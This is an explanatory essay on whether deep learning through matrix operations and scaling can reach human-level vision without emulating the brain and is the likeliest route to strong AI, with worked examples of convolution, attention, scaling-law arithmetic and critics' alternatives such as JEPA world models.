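# Deep learning, human-level vision and the route to strong AI

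## What the claim says and how a vision network computes

Deep learning is a way of building computer programs by training them on examples instead of writing out the steps of the task. Engineers set up a network, a long chain of arithmetic containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure changes the weights until the network's outputs on a large collection of examples come close to the right answers. "Deep" refers to the number of layers in the chain. Deep learning became the dominant method in computer vision after 2012, when a deep network nearly halved the error rate in ImageNet, a contest in naming the objects in photographs.

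Some researchers draw a much larger conclusion from that success. They claim, roughly, that a system can learn to see as well as a person by multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), applying a simple function to the results and adjusting its weights to reduce error. In their view, building such a system doesn't require copying the brain. They also argue that because the same method improves on many other tasks with more data and computing power, it is the most plausible route to strong AI, meaning a system that can do the full range of intellectual work people can do.

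That is three claims, and they need different evidence. The vision claim is that simple operations with learned weights are enough for human-level vision, and comparisons between machines and people provide direct evidence about it. The biology claim is that reaching human-level vision does not require emulating a brain. The route claim extrapolates from vision to all abilities, so tests of vision alone cannot settle it. It is also comparative, so the "most plausible" route could still have poor odds if every other route has worse ones.

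People do hold some of these claims without the others. Andrej Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0* describes a typical network as, to a first approximation, a sandwich of two operations, and predicts that artificial general intelligence will "certainly" take this form. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, three of the method's founders, were more guarded in *Deep Learning for AI*, their 2021 Turing Award lecture. They called it very surprising that such a simple approach works so well, but held that current deep learning had fundamental deficiencies "that cannot be overcome by scaling alone". Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods that build in human knowledge, and gave vision as one of his examples. His argument supports the route claim only indirectly, because it favours search and learning in general, and some other learning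 method could use the computation better.

### A filter, and the same filter as a matrix

To a computer, a grey picture is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Here is a very small one, dark except for a bright strip on the right, and next to it a filter that responds to vertical edges:

```
picture                 filter

10  10  10  90          -1   0   1
10  10  10  90          -1   0   1
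10  10  10  90          -1   0   1
10  10  10  90
```

To apply the filter, lay it over the top left 3 by 3 block of the picture, multiply each filter number by the pixel beneath it, and add up the nine products. The left column gives −30, the middle column nothing, and the right column +30, so the answer is 0. Now slide the filter one column to the right. The left column gives −30 again, but the right column now covers the bright strip and gives +270, for a total of 240. Moving down a row and repeating fills in the rest:

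```
0   240
0   240
```

The output is zero where the picture is uniform and large where brightness changes sharply. Adding 50 to every pixel would not change the output, since the filter measures only differences in brightness. This sliding operation is called convolution, and a convolutional network consists largely of layers that perform it with many different filters. Each filter produces its own output grid, and the next layer's filters run over the whole stack of grids.

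Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, use a grid and filter of just these sizes to show that the sliding is a matrix product in disguise. Read the picture row by row into a single list of 16 numbers. Then build a matrix with one row for each of the four filter positions:

```
-1  0  1  0   -1  0  1  0   -1  0  1  0    0  0  0  0
 0 -1  0  1    0 -1  0  1    0 -1  0  1    0  0  0  0
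 0  0  0  0   -1  0  1  0   -1  0  1  0   -1  0  1  0
 0  0  0  0    0 -1  0  1    0 -1  0  1    0 -1  0  1
```

Multiplying this matrix by the list means multiplying each row's entries by the 16 corresponding pixels and summing the products. The result is 0, 240, 0, 240, the same four numbers as before.

Of the matrix's 64 entries, 28 must be zero whatever the filter, and the other 36 hold four copies of the same nine weights. This structure reflects a convolutional network's built-in assumption that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere. It also greatly reduces the number of weights. For a grey picture 224 pixels on a side, an unrestricted matrix producing the same size of output as a 3 by 3 filter would need about 2.5 billion weights instead of nine.

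Software usually arranges the multiplication differently. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) describes the common method, which copies each block under the filter into a column, sets the columns side by side to form a table, and multiplies the flattened filter by that table. In the example, the filter is a row of nine numbers and the table is 9 by 4. The copying is worthwhile because modern chips run one large matrix product much faster than many small loops that fetch numbers from scattered places in memory.

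### Why matrices alone are not enough

So "it is all matrix multiplication" is strictly wrong, and the error matters because a network that only multiplied by matrices could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't. The online course *LLM Inference Engineer · Day 03* gives the short proof. If a network multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ and the result by a second matrix W₂, the output W₂(W₁x) equals (W₂W₁)x, and W₂W₁ is just another matrix. A hundred such layers collapse into one in the same way. Adding a constant to each layer's output, as many networks do, does not help, because the constants also merge into one.

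The edge filter gives +240 for a step from dark to bright and −240 for the mirror-image step from bright to dark. No single matrix can detect both edges with the same response, because reversing the sign of a matrix's input always reverses the sign of its output. Instead, we can run the filter and its negative side by side, replace every negative result with zero, and add the two outputs. Either kind of edge then gives 240.

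The other layer in Karpathy's sandwich is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and is the most common nonlinear function in deep learning. Teaching material from EPFL, a Swiss technical university, shows its effect in a network with one input and four ReLUs. Each unit contributes a line that is flat up to some point and sloped beyond it, so the graph of the output consists of straight pieces with a bend where each unit switches on. More units allow more bends, and later layers can further bend the output of earlier ones. Convolutional networks often add pooling, which keeps only the largest value (or the average) in each small window. Pooling shrinks the grids and makes the output less sensitive to small shifts of the picture.

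A complete network can have only a few steps. The tutorial *Hello Deep Learning* builds one that reads handwritten digits. The network flattens the image into a list of numbers, multiplies the list by a matrix, and sets negative results to zero. It repeats the multiplication and zeroing with a second matrix, then multiplies by a third. This produces ten numbers, one per digit, which a final formula turns into probabilities.

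### How the weights get their values

The weights in the edge filter above were chosen by hand, and vision researchers worked much like that for decades. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (Yuille and Kersten, 2026) gives the example of finding edges by convolving an image with a fixed filter and thresholding the result. Deep learning uses nearly the same arithmetic, but the training procedure sets the weights.

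Training needs a single number, the loss, that measures how wrong the network is. In the digit reader it comes from the probability that the network gives to the correct digit. A probability of about 95% means a loss of 0.05, while a network that spread its bets evenly over the ten digits would have a loss of about 2.3. Gradient descent then changes every weight w a little in the direction that lowers the loss L:

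w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The slope ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the slope is 2 and η is 0.01, the weight goes down by 0.02. The procedure then repeats with fresh examples, many thousands of times.

The University of Virginia's *Machine Learning is Calculus Plus Linear Algebra* explains that following the slope downhill finds the minimum of a convex function, which is shaped like a bowl. The loss of a deep network isn't convex, so that argument doesn't guarantee a good result. Experiments show that the method often gives one anyway, which is part of what Bengio and colleagues found surprising.

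The remaining problem is to find millions of slopes efficiently. Nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network would take millions of runs for a single step. Backpropagation gets all the slopes from one backward pass. It starts at the loss and works out how much the loss would change with each output of the last layer. It then uses the chain rule of calculus to compute the same thing for each earlier layer in turn, back to the first. For a layer that multiplies by a matrix, the backward step multiplies by the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped. In Dumoulin and Visin's example, this step takes in four numbers and produces sixteen, one per pixel. A ReLU passes each value back unchanged if the unit was on and replaces it with zero if the unit was off. Since each of the nine filter weights acts at four positions, its slope is the sum of four contributions.

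So learning uses nearly the same operations as seeing, which helps explain why hardware built for fast matrix products speeds up both. It also means the designer's part is small. In the terms of *Software 2.0*, people supply the examples and a rough skeleton of a program, and the search fills in the rest.

### Patches and attention

In each layer of a convolutional network, information travels only as far as the filter reaches, so opposite corners of a picture may not affect each other until many layers later. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) removed that restriction with the vision transformer, which they introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. They took the transformer, which other researchers had designed for translating text, and applied it to pictures with as few changes as possible.

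The training images measured 224 by 224 pixels. Cutting one into squares of 16 by 16 pixels gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches, and the network handles each patch much as it would handle a word. A patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The first layer multiplies each patch's values by a learned matrix. In the smallest of the three models that matrix is 768 by 768, so this step takes 196 × 768 × 768, or about 116 million, multiplications. The network also adds to each patch a learned list of numbers tied to its position. Without these numbers, the later layers would treat the patches as unordered.

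The next step, attention, uses three more learned matrices to turn each patch's list into a query, a key and a value. To update a patch, the network multiplies its query entry by entry with every patch's key and sums the products, which gives one matching score per patch. It divides the scores by a constant to keep them moderate, then applies the softmax function to turn them into positive shares that add up to 1. The patch's new content is the sum of all the values, weighted by those shares. In symbols, the output is softmax(qkᵀ/√d)v, where q, k and v are the tables of queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query.

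Suppose there were only three patches, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the new content comes mostly from the best-matching patch, wherever it lies in the picture. In each layer, the smallest model runs twelve of these comparisons in parallel, each with its own learned matrices, and then combines their outputs. Every patch then passes separately through two larger matrices, with a smooth function similar to the ReLU between them.

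The model has twelve such layers. Based on its published sizes, processing one image takes about 1.4 billion multiplications per layer and about 17.5 billion in all. About 4% of the work in each layer is comparing patches and mixing their values, and nearly all the rest is multiplying by stored weights.

That 4% does something an ordinary layer cannot, because its table of shares is computed from each picture, while a trained filter stays the same for every picture. Bengio and colleagues saw this as a real change in what networks are, since a layer can now select which inputs to combine. Describing a modern vision system as a fixed stack of matrices leaves out this selection.

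Dividing the image into patches also reduces computation. In every layer, the network compares each of the 196 patches with every patch, including itself, which makes 38,416 pairs. Comparing single pixels this way would make about 2.5 billion pairs.

Little of this is specific to vision. As Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out, convolution builds the two-dimensional layout of a picture into every layer, while their network starts with no information about which patches are neighbours and has to learn this from examples. After training, nearby patches had similar position lists, and the pattern of similarities reflected the picture's rows and columns.

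### What "human-level" and "strong" mean

Much of the disagreement about machine vision comes from people measuring different things. A photograph of a child on a stool, reaching for a pan on a stove, could be used to test several tasks. The narrowest is object recognition, where the system outputs the word "child". Segmentation is harder and means marking exactly which pixels belong to the child, the stool and the pan. Depth estimation means judging how far the hand is from the handle. A system might also have to locate the child's joints or recognise the action as reaching. The broadest task is understanding the scene, which includes seeing that the pan may be hot and that the stool could tip, and answering questions about either.

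According to Yuille and Kersten, researchers split vision into modules of this sort because the whole was too complicated to study at once. But people can then mistake success on one module for success at vision as a whole. The title of a 2014 news article from MIT's McGovern Institute, *In one aspect of vision computers catch up to primate brain*, correctly limits the claim to one aspect, which was object recognition.

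From here on, human-level vision means matching people across the visual tasks they do easily, including under unfamiliar conditions. A system can meet this standard and still make mistakes, as people do. Yuille and Kersten note that people attending to one thing can miss a gorilla in the room, and that evolution did not shape our eyes for finding tumours in scans. A machine could beat people at reading scans and still fall far short of human-level vision.

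"Strong AI" has caused even more confusion because it has two meanings. The philosopher John Searle introduced the phrase in 1980 for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind and understand things, which he argued was false. Writers on the future of technology use it for a level of ability. Dettmers (2015), for example, summarises a forecast by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that puts strong AI, meaning the first intelligence that is human-like or better, at around 2030. The route claim concerns only ability, so somebody could accept all of Searle's argument and still expect machines to do every kind of intellectual work without having minds.

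### Three degrees of debt to biology

The biology claim is also ambiguous, because "not copying the brain" can mean several things. A framework from the vision scientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio, which Yuille and Kersten set out, helps to separate them. It describes any seeing system at three levels: its goal, the procedure that reaches the goal, and the physical material that carries out the procedure.

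Brain emulation would mean running a model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce what that brain does. The model would copy nearly everything from biology, including much of how the cells behave. Engineers can also borrow from biology more loosely, taking an idea about the procedure and leaving the rest. Convolutional networks came about this way, from studies of the ventral stream, the chain of brain areas that primates use to recognise objects. The ReLU has a similar background, since neuroscientists had long proposed something like it for real neurons. Engineers who ignore biology keep only the goal of getting information about the world from images, and they choose the procedure by what trains well on the available chips.

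The vision transformer was adapted from language processing, and its design takes little directly from biology. But it is still a network of simple units that learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections, an idea that Bengio and colleagues trace to observations about how brains work. It is hard to find any deep learning method that is completely independent of biology.

The biology claim is only that emulating the brain is unnecessary, so showing that convolution came from the visual cortex does not refute it. Sutton goes further and wants researchers to stop building in "how we think we think", which would also rule out some borrowing from the brain. But he objects mainly to hand-coded knowledge of things like space and objects, and he might accept a learning rule taken from neuroscience if it kept improving with more computation. Engineers may have built today's systems with a few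 old ideas from the brain, but this gives defenders of deep learning only weak evidence about whether the next improvement will need a new one.

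## The case for scaling deep learning without copying the brain

Researchers who expect scaling to lead to strong AI seldom set out the whole case in one place. By scaling they mean adding training compute, data and weights while keeping the method much the same. Put together from several of them, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People recognise what is in a photograph within a fraction of a second, and neurons are slow. The brain therefore has time for only a few steps in sequence, so a network with a modest number of layers should have enough steps too.
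2. The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, has much the same structure whether it handles sight, sound or movement. Vision probably needs no special method, so a method that masters vision may master much else.
3. Over decades of AI research, general methods that can use more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge, and computation keeps getting cheaper.
4. The error of deep networks falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, so builders can roughly predict what a larger system will gain.
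5. The most plausible route to strong AI is therefore to keep training larger networks on more data.

The speed and cortex premises rest on facts about the brain, but they are consistent with the biology claim. The facts serve only as evidence that a certain kind of solution exists, and using that evidence doesn't require copying the solution.

### Seeing in a few steps

Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot measured how fast people see in *Speed of processing in the human visual system* (1996). They flashed a photograph for 20 milliseconds, and volunteers who had never seen it before had to decide whether it contained an animal. People get about 94% of such pictures right. Because reaction times include the time needed to move a hand, the researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. About 150 milliseconds after the flash, a signal appeared that was specific to the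 pictures without an animal, so by then the brain had evidently done enough visual processing to tell the two kinds of picture apart.

The figure looks close to a minimum. In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001) trained people on some of the photographs for three weeks. Their processing became no faster, and they took no longer with completely new scenes than with very familiar ones. According to a review by the vision scientist Rufin VanRullen, cells in the monkey temporal cortex that respond most strongly to particular objects do so within about 100 milliseconds.

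Neurons need a few milliseconds to do anything. In *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987) used this to derive what they called the hundred-step rule. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. At a few milliseconds per step, that gives the brain time for about a hundred steps, while the best AI programs of the day needed millions and were less general. The brain makes up for its slowness by having about 100 billion neurons working at once. For the animal pictures, 150 milliseconds allows at most 15 steps of 10 milliseconds each.

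Ilya Sutskever, who helped build the 2012 ImageNet network and later co-founded OpenAI, turned the rule into a prediction. In a 2014 talk, he argued that a large network with ten layers could do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second. He added that success was guaranteed if the dataset and network were big enough. In December 2024, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, he explained that he had chosen ten layers for the 2014 talk because researchers then knew how to train networks of that depth.

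One obvious weakness is that a single "step" can contain many smaller ones. Teaching material from the University of Hong Kong compares it to pressing "print", which is one step for the user and a great many for the machine. A neuron may also do a lot of computation between one signal and the next. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) found that networks needed five to eight layers to reproduce a detailed simulation of one cortical cell well. If each of Sutskever's ten steps involves that much computation, the equivalent network has 50 to 80 layers. A critical summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), also disputes the assumption that an artificial neuron does the work of a biological one, and calls the ten-layer claim "extraordinarily dubious".

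That is a good reason to drop the number ten, but it weakens the premise less, because the premise requires only a depth that engineers can build. In 2021, Bengio and colleagues described a 50-layer network as the most common member of the most popular family of convolutional networks.

A harder test uses pictures for which one forward pass isn't enough. The vision networks described so far pass signals only forwards, but the brain's visual areas also have many recurrent connections, which carry signals sideways and back to earlier stages. In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution of core object recognition behavior*, Kar and colleagues (2019) collected hundreds of "challenge" images that primates recognised well and forward-only networks did not, along with "control" images on which the networks did as well as the primates. They then recorded from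 the last stage of the ventral stream in monkeys. Activity sufficient to identify the object emerged about 30 milliseconds later for the challenge images than for the controls, and forward-only networks predicted this late activity poorly.

Defenders of the speed argument can fairly reply that if a loop runs a fixed number of times, an engineer can unroll it into extra layers, one for each pass, all using the same weights. At 10 milliseconds per step, a delay of 30 milliseconds corresponds to about three more layers. Kar's team found some support for this, since both very deep forward-only networks and shallower networks with loops predicted the late activity better. So the brain does seem to use recurrence on difficult pictures, but a network without loops can probably do equivalent work with more layers. Loops might still be worth borrowing because they save weights.

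The argument also covers only what people can do at a glance. Spotting an animal is a much smaller achievement than understanding a scene, and people with more time move their eyes, check again and think, so the number of steps has no fixed limit. Bengio and colleagues described deep learning as most successful at perception and other tasks that people do without effort, and thought its use for tasks that need a deliberate series of steps was still in its infancy. Language models have since partly overcome this problem by producing an answer piece by piece and taking each piece as new input, so that a network of fixed depth runs many times. Results in mathematics and coding are better evidence than results in vision of how far this method can go.

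Even if all these objections fail, the speed argument shows only that suitable weights exist. Training still has to find them, and Feldman and colleagues did not expect learning to do that alone. They wanted people to analyse each problem and design the network's structure to fit it, and treated learning as a way to improve the design, "not as a replacement for analysis and design".

Sutskever's guarantee of success therefore needs separate evidence, and the 2012 ImageNet result provides some. Bengio and colleagues write that the winning network had a few new features but was basically the kind of convolutional network LeCun's group had been developing for years. They credit the win mainly to a training set of more than a million labelled images and to efficient use of graphics chips. This supports Sutskever's argument, at least for naming objects, because training found good weights for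 an old design once there was enough data and computation.

### The same cortex for seeing and hearing

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the cortex does much the same thing everywhere. Most areas have six layers and similar kinds of cells, connected in similar ways within narrow columns that run down from the surface. He argued that an area is visual or auditory mainly because of where its inputs come from and where its outputs go.

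Mriganka Sur's group at MIT tested the idea by operating on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the relay station that normally passes sound to the cortex. As the ferrets grew up, their auditory cortex received signals from the eye. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) found cells there that responded to edges at particular angles. The cells were about as sharply tuned as those in normal visual cortex, and cells that preferred similar angles sat close together.

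Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) tested whether the ferrets could see with this tissue. They rewired only one side of the brain, then trained the ferrets through the normal side to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound. When they showed a light that only the rewired auditory cortex could register, the ferrets went to the spout for light.

Blindness from birth provides a natural version of the ferret experiment. Bedny and colleagues (2011) found that parts of the visual cortex in people born blind respond to spoken language. This goes beyond the ferret result, which only showed one sense standing in for another, because language is much closer to what people usually mean by intelligence.

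The brain seems to apply a fairly uniform design to different problems. In his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen expects that once researchers have an AI design they can use in the same way, ever larger versions of it will develop more sophisticated behaviour, because that is the easiest way to do well on all their training data.

The rewired cortex handled vision imperfectly, though. Sharma's team found that its map of preferred angles was less orderly than in normal visual cortex, and von Melchner's team found that the ferrets could not see stripes as fine through the rewired pathway as through the normal one. Cortical areas may differ from the start in ways that suit their usual work. Some differences are visible under a microscope. Motor cortex, for example, has very little of one of the six layers. The cortex also works with other structures, such as the hippocampus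 and the cerebellum, whose circuits look quite different. A single cortical method might therefore be only part of what a brain needs.

There is a wider gap between how the cortex learns and how deep networks learn. If the cortex uses one method for everything, then some general method exists, but it may not be gradient descent, and a system good at vision may not be good at other things. Chess programs, for example, reached world-class play using methods that were useless for translating a sentence.

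For this reason the most persuasive evidence of generality comes from engineering. The transformer was first used to translate text and, with few changes, was then used to recognise images. Bengio and colleagues report that others have used it to solve integrals and differential equations symbolically. The ferret experiments make such generality less surprising, but they could not have shown which design would achieve it.

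### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argues from a pattern he sees repeatedly in the history of AI. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying to do. Then progress levels off, and a breakthrough eventually comes from people who relied instead on search or learning with much more computation.

The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had been trying to capture how strong players think. About twenty years later, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers had looked for edges, tried to describe objects as assemblies of cylinders, or designed image features by hand. Sutton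 says the field has discarded these methods, and that modern networks have little built in beyond convolution.

He attributes this to the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers tend to plan as if the amount available to them were fixed, in which case using human knowledge would be the best way to improve a program. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the rest.

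The robotics researcher Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that people designed convolution, which saves a network from having to learn that a cat on the left of an image is the same as a cat on the right. People also design the rest of the network and prepare its training data. Brooks argued that human ingenuity has only moved to a different part of the system.

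Brooks was right about the networks of the time, but some later results favoured Sutton. The vision transformer lacks most of the built-in assumption that Brooks had in mind, yet with enough training images it matched or beat convolutional networks. This supports Sutton only in part, because the model still learned from pictures that people had taken and categories that people had chosen.

The lesson gives the route claim only limited support. It generalises from a handful of fields and does not specify when the general method should win. It also depends on computation continuing to get cheaper. In recent years AI companies have gained much of their extra computation by spending more, and budgets cannot keep growing the way chip performance did.

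### What ten times the compute buys

In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) measured how much scaling helps in vision. They trained vision transformers with five million to two billion weights on one million to three billion images. Training used from less than one to more than 10,000 core-days of compute, where a core-day is one core of a Google TPUv3 chip running for a day. Most of the images came from a private Google collection with about 30,000 categories and noisy, partly automatic labels.

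The researchers then tested each network on ImageNet in two ways. In fine-tuning, they kept training all the weights on ImageNet's labelled pictures. In the ten-example test, they froze the network and trained only a final layer, using ten pictures of each kind of object. The second test better measures what the network had already learned.

For fine-tuning, Zhai and colleagues fitted this formula to the best networks at each level of compute:

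E = 0.09 + 0.26 × (C + 0.01)^(−0.35)

E is the error rate, the share of pictures that the network misnames, and C is the training compute in core-days. The exponent, −0.35, determines how fast the error falls as compute increases. The 0.26 is roughly the part of the error that more compute could still remove after one core-day. The 0.09 means that, according to the formula, the network would still misname 9% of the pictures even with unlimited compute.

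The 0.01 matters only for tiny amounts of compute. Zhai and colleagues included a term of this kind because even a trivial guess is sometimes right, so very small networks do better than a plain power law would predict. The term doesn't fully correct for this with the published constants, since the formula still gives an impossible error rate of 139% at zero compute. The formula describes the range of networks that the team trained and should not be extrapolated far beyond it.

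Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the removable error by 10^(−0.35), or about 0.45. In other words, it eliminates about 55% of whatever error remains above the floor. The formula for the ten-example test has a floor of 0.12 and a slightly gentler slope. Putting values into both formulas gives:

| Training compute (core-days) | Error after fine-tuning | Error with ten examples per class |
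|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9% | 67.1% |
| 10 | 20.6% | 41.7% |
| 100 | 14.2% | 26.4% |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 18.9% |
| 10,000 | 10.0% | 15.3% |
| 100,000 (extrapolated) | 9.5% | 13.6% |

The first tenfold increase removes about 14 percentage points of fine-tuning error. The step from 1,000 to 10,000 core-days removes about 1.3 points, or about 640 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Enthusiasts can point out that the removable error keeps shrinking by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in compute, while sceptics can point out that halving it takes about seven times as much compute every time.

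The largest network, with nearly two billion weights, reached 9.55% error after fine-tuning and about 15.1% with ten examples. But Zhai and colleagues saw signs that the biggest networks were starting to do worse than the fitted curve predicted. On a test of recognising bird species from ten examples each, the largest network scored 88.8%, while one with about half as many weights scored 89.8%.

Many ImageNet pictures contain several objects or have a doubtful label, so a network can be marked wrong for a reasonable answer. This makes the error floor a poor measure of the limits of machine vision. Zhai and colleagues think their results support the idea that ImageNet itself has a performance ceiling. On a version with corrected labels, their largest network beat an earlier one by only about 0.1 points.

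The constants also change with the training data. When the team repeated the study on a public collection of up to 13 million images, a formula of the same shape still fitted the ten-example results, but the floor was 24% and the removable error fell much faster, by about 75% for every tenfold increase in compute. Anyone who wants to predict how a new kind of system will perform therefore has to train several sizes of it first and fit new constants.

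Builders have to increase weights, data and compute together to keep a network on the curve. One of the smallest networks, with about 5.5 million weights, got about 52% right in the ten-example test whether it trained on 30 million images or three billion, because it was too small to use the extra data. A network with 303 million weights was limited by data instead. On 30 million images it peaked at 72.2% and then got worse with more training, while on three billion it reached 81.5%. Of weights, data and compute, data may be the hardest to increase a hundredfold.

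Larger networks also needed fewer images to reach a given level of performance. The smallest of the three networks compared had to see nearly 100 times as many images as the largest to match its performance on the ten-example test. This is one of the scaling view's better answers to the complaint that deep learning needs too many examples, since making the network bigger may be part of the remedy.

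How designers use the compute matters too. *Getting ViT in Shape* (2023) criticised "blindly scaling up" vision models and worked out better proportions for a vision transformer's depth and width. Google's resulting network, with about 400 million weights, reached 90.3% on ImageNet after fine-tuning, almost matching the earlier network with nearly two billion. The gain came from clever design, but it fits the scaling programme because the paper found the proportions by fitting scaling laws.

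A lower error rate on ImageNet also does not necessarily mean better vision in general. CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures, scored 85.4% on ImageNet, while Zhai's largest network scored 90.45%. But on ObjectNet, which shows household objects at odd angles and in unexpected places, CLIP led by 72.3% to 70.5%. Zhai and colleagues suggest that CLIP benefited from not being fine-tuned on ImageNet. They also warn that their conclusions may not hold at larger scales or for other families of network.

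Similar curves appear outside vision, which may matter more for the claim about the route to strong AI. Kaplan and colleagues had already found power laws for language models in 2020, and OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, followed from that work. Henighan and colleagues found them for networks that generate images and other kinds of data. So the expectation that scaling will help does not come from vision alone. But each curve predicts an average error on a fixed kind of test, so we cannot tell from it what level of error would amount to human-level vision, much less strong AI.

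### Who holds the view now

The scaling view was once a minority position. In a December 2024 letter published in *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng recalled that scaling up deep learning had been controversial but turned out to be right. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, still defends a broad version of the view that he has called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis. He thinks clever techniques matter much less than the amount of compute, the quantity and quality of data, the length of training, and a training goal that keeps rewarding improvement.

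Two of the people most often quoted in favour of scaling have qualified their positions. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that he did not see large language models as the way to real intelligence. They use a great deal of computation, in the spirit of his essay, but they get their knowledge by imitating text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience, by acting and finding out what happens, to overtake them. He still believes the bitter lesson, and suspects that language models will become another example of a method that relies on human knowledge and is overtaken by one that doesn't.

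The change in Sutskever's position is more striking. When Patel interviewed him in 2023, while Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, one chapter of the interview had the heading "New ideas are overrated". In his NeurIPS talk of December 2024, Sutskever said that pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model, would end in its current form because there is only one internet to learn from. Patel titled their second interview, in November 2025, "We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research".

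In that interview, Sutskever dated the age of scaling to about 2020 to 2025. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* reports that he thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do. The far end of the vision curve shows a similarly modest gain, as a hundredfold increase from 1,000 to 100,000 core-days would reduce the error from 11.3% to 9.5%. The comparison is only suggestive, because Sutskever was talking about language models and a much wider range of abilities.

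He also said that companies may now spend more compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, than on pre-training, though he attributed this to what people say on Twitter. He added that reinforcement learning teaches the model relatively little for the compute it uses. His critic on the forum infers that scaling is becoming too expensive to continue for long, which is reasonable if the spending figures are right. If half of a training run's budget goes to reinforcement learning, doing ten times as much of it would make the whole run five and a half times as expensive.

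Sutskever's deeper worry is about how models learn. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as saying that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". In another passage Kellogg quotes, Sutskever argues that a human being is not an AGI (artificial general intelligence, close to what strong AI means here), because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning. He imagines building something more like a brilliant 15-year-old, who knows little but can go out and learn a job. Such a system would do the full range of intellectual work only after learning on the job, so its speed of learning would matter more than its score when first built.

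None of this contradicts the claim that deep networks can learn to see. After the interview, Sutskever wrote on X that scaling would keep producing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing. He has not said publicly what he thinks it is, only that his company, Safe Superintelligence, is working on it.

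## The case that deep learning needs new principles

Other critics of scaling are more specific than Sutskever about what is missing. Yann LeCun wants systems that learn from video to predict abstract states of the world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks networks need mechanisms for handling symbols, and the psychologist Brenden Lake and his colleagues make a related case for causal models. François Chollet, an engineer who designs tests for AI, objects to the way the field measures progress. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so he considers a high score weak evidence of intelligence if it took enormous amounts of training data. All of these critics compare machines with people without arguing that engineers should copy the brain.

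### Predicting states instead of pixels

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to build what he calls world models, which predict what will happen next and what an action would change. His company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion before it had a product, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that in July 2026 he was still calling large language models a dead end.

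His argument starts from a difference between text and video. A language model predicts the next word by giving a probability to every entry in a fixed vocabulary, so it can easily represent uncertainty. No such list is possible for video, because even a greyscale patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 256 levels of brightness has about 10^154 possible contents.

A simple alternative is to predict each pixel's brightness and penalise the squared error. Suppose a bright ball is equally likely to roll left or right, and pixels are 100 where the ball is and 0 elsewhere. The guess with the lowest average squared error is 50 in both places, so the network predicts a grey ball on each side, which never happens. Modern video generators avoid this blur by producing one sharp possibility at a time. But they still have to draw every leaf and blade of grass, which LeCun thinks is wasted effort for a system that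 needs to understand the scene.

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts a description of the missing part of a scene instead of its pixels. The network learns the description too. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained such a system at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. Each training step goes like this:

1. Cut a clip into blocks 16 pixels square and two frames deep. A clip of 16 frames at 256 by 256 pixels gives 2,048 blocks.
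2. Remove some of the blocks and run the rest through an encoder, which is a vision transformer. It turns each block into a list of numbers called an embedding.
3. Give a second network, the predictor, these embeddings and the positions of the missing blocks. It outputs a predicted embedding for each missing block.
4. Run a slowly changing copy of the encoder on the complete clip to get the target embeddings.
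5. Adjust the weights of the encoder and predictor to bring the predictions closer to the targets.

The loss is ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences. Here x is the clip with blocks missing, y is the complete clip and Δ gives the missing positions. E is the encoder, P the predictor and Ē the slow copy.

The system could minimize this loss without learning anything if the encoder gave every block the same embedding, because the predictor would then always be right. Researchers call this collapse. It can't happen when the targets are pixels, because the network can't change them. In V-JEPA 2, the slow copy guards against collapse, since training never adjusts it directly to make the predictions easier.

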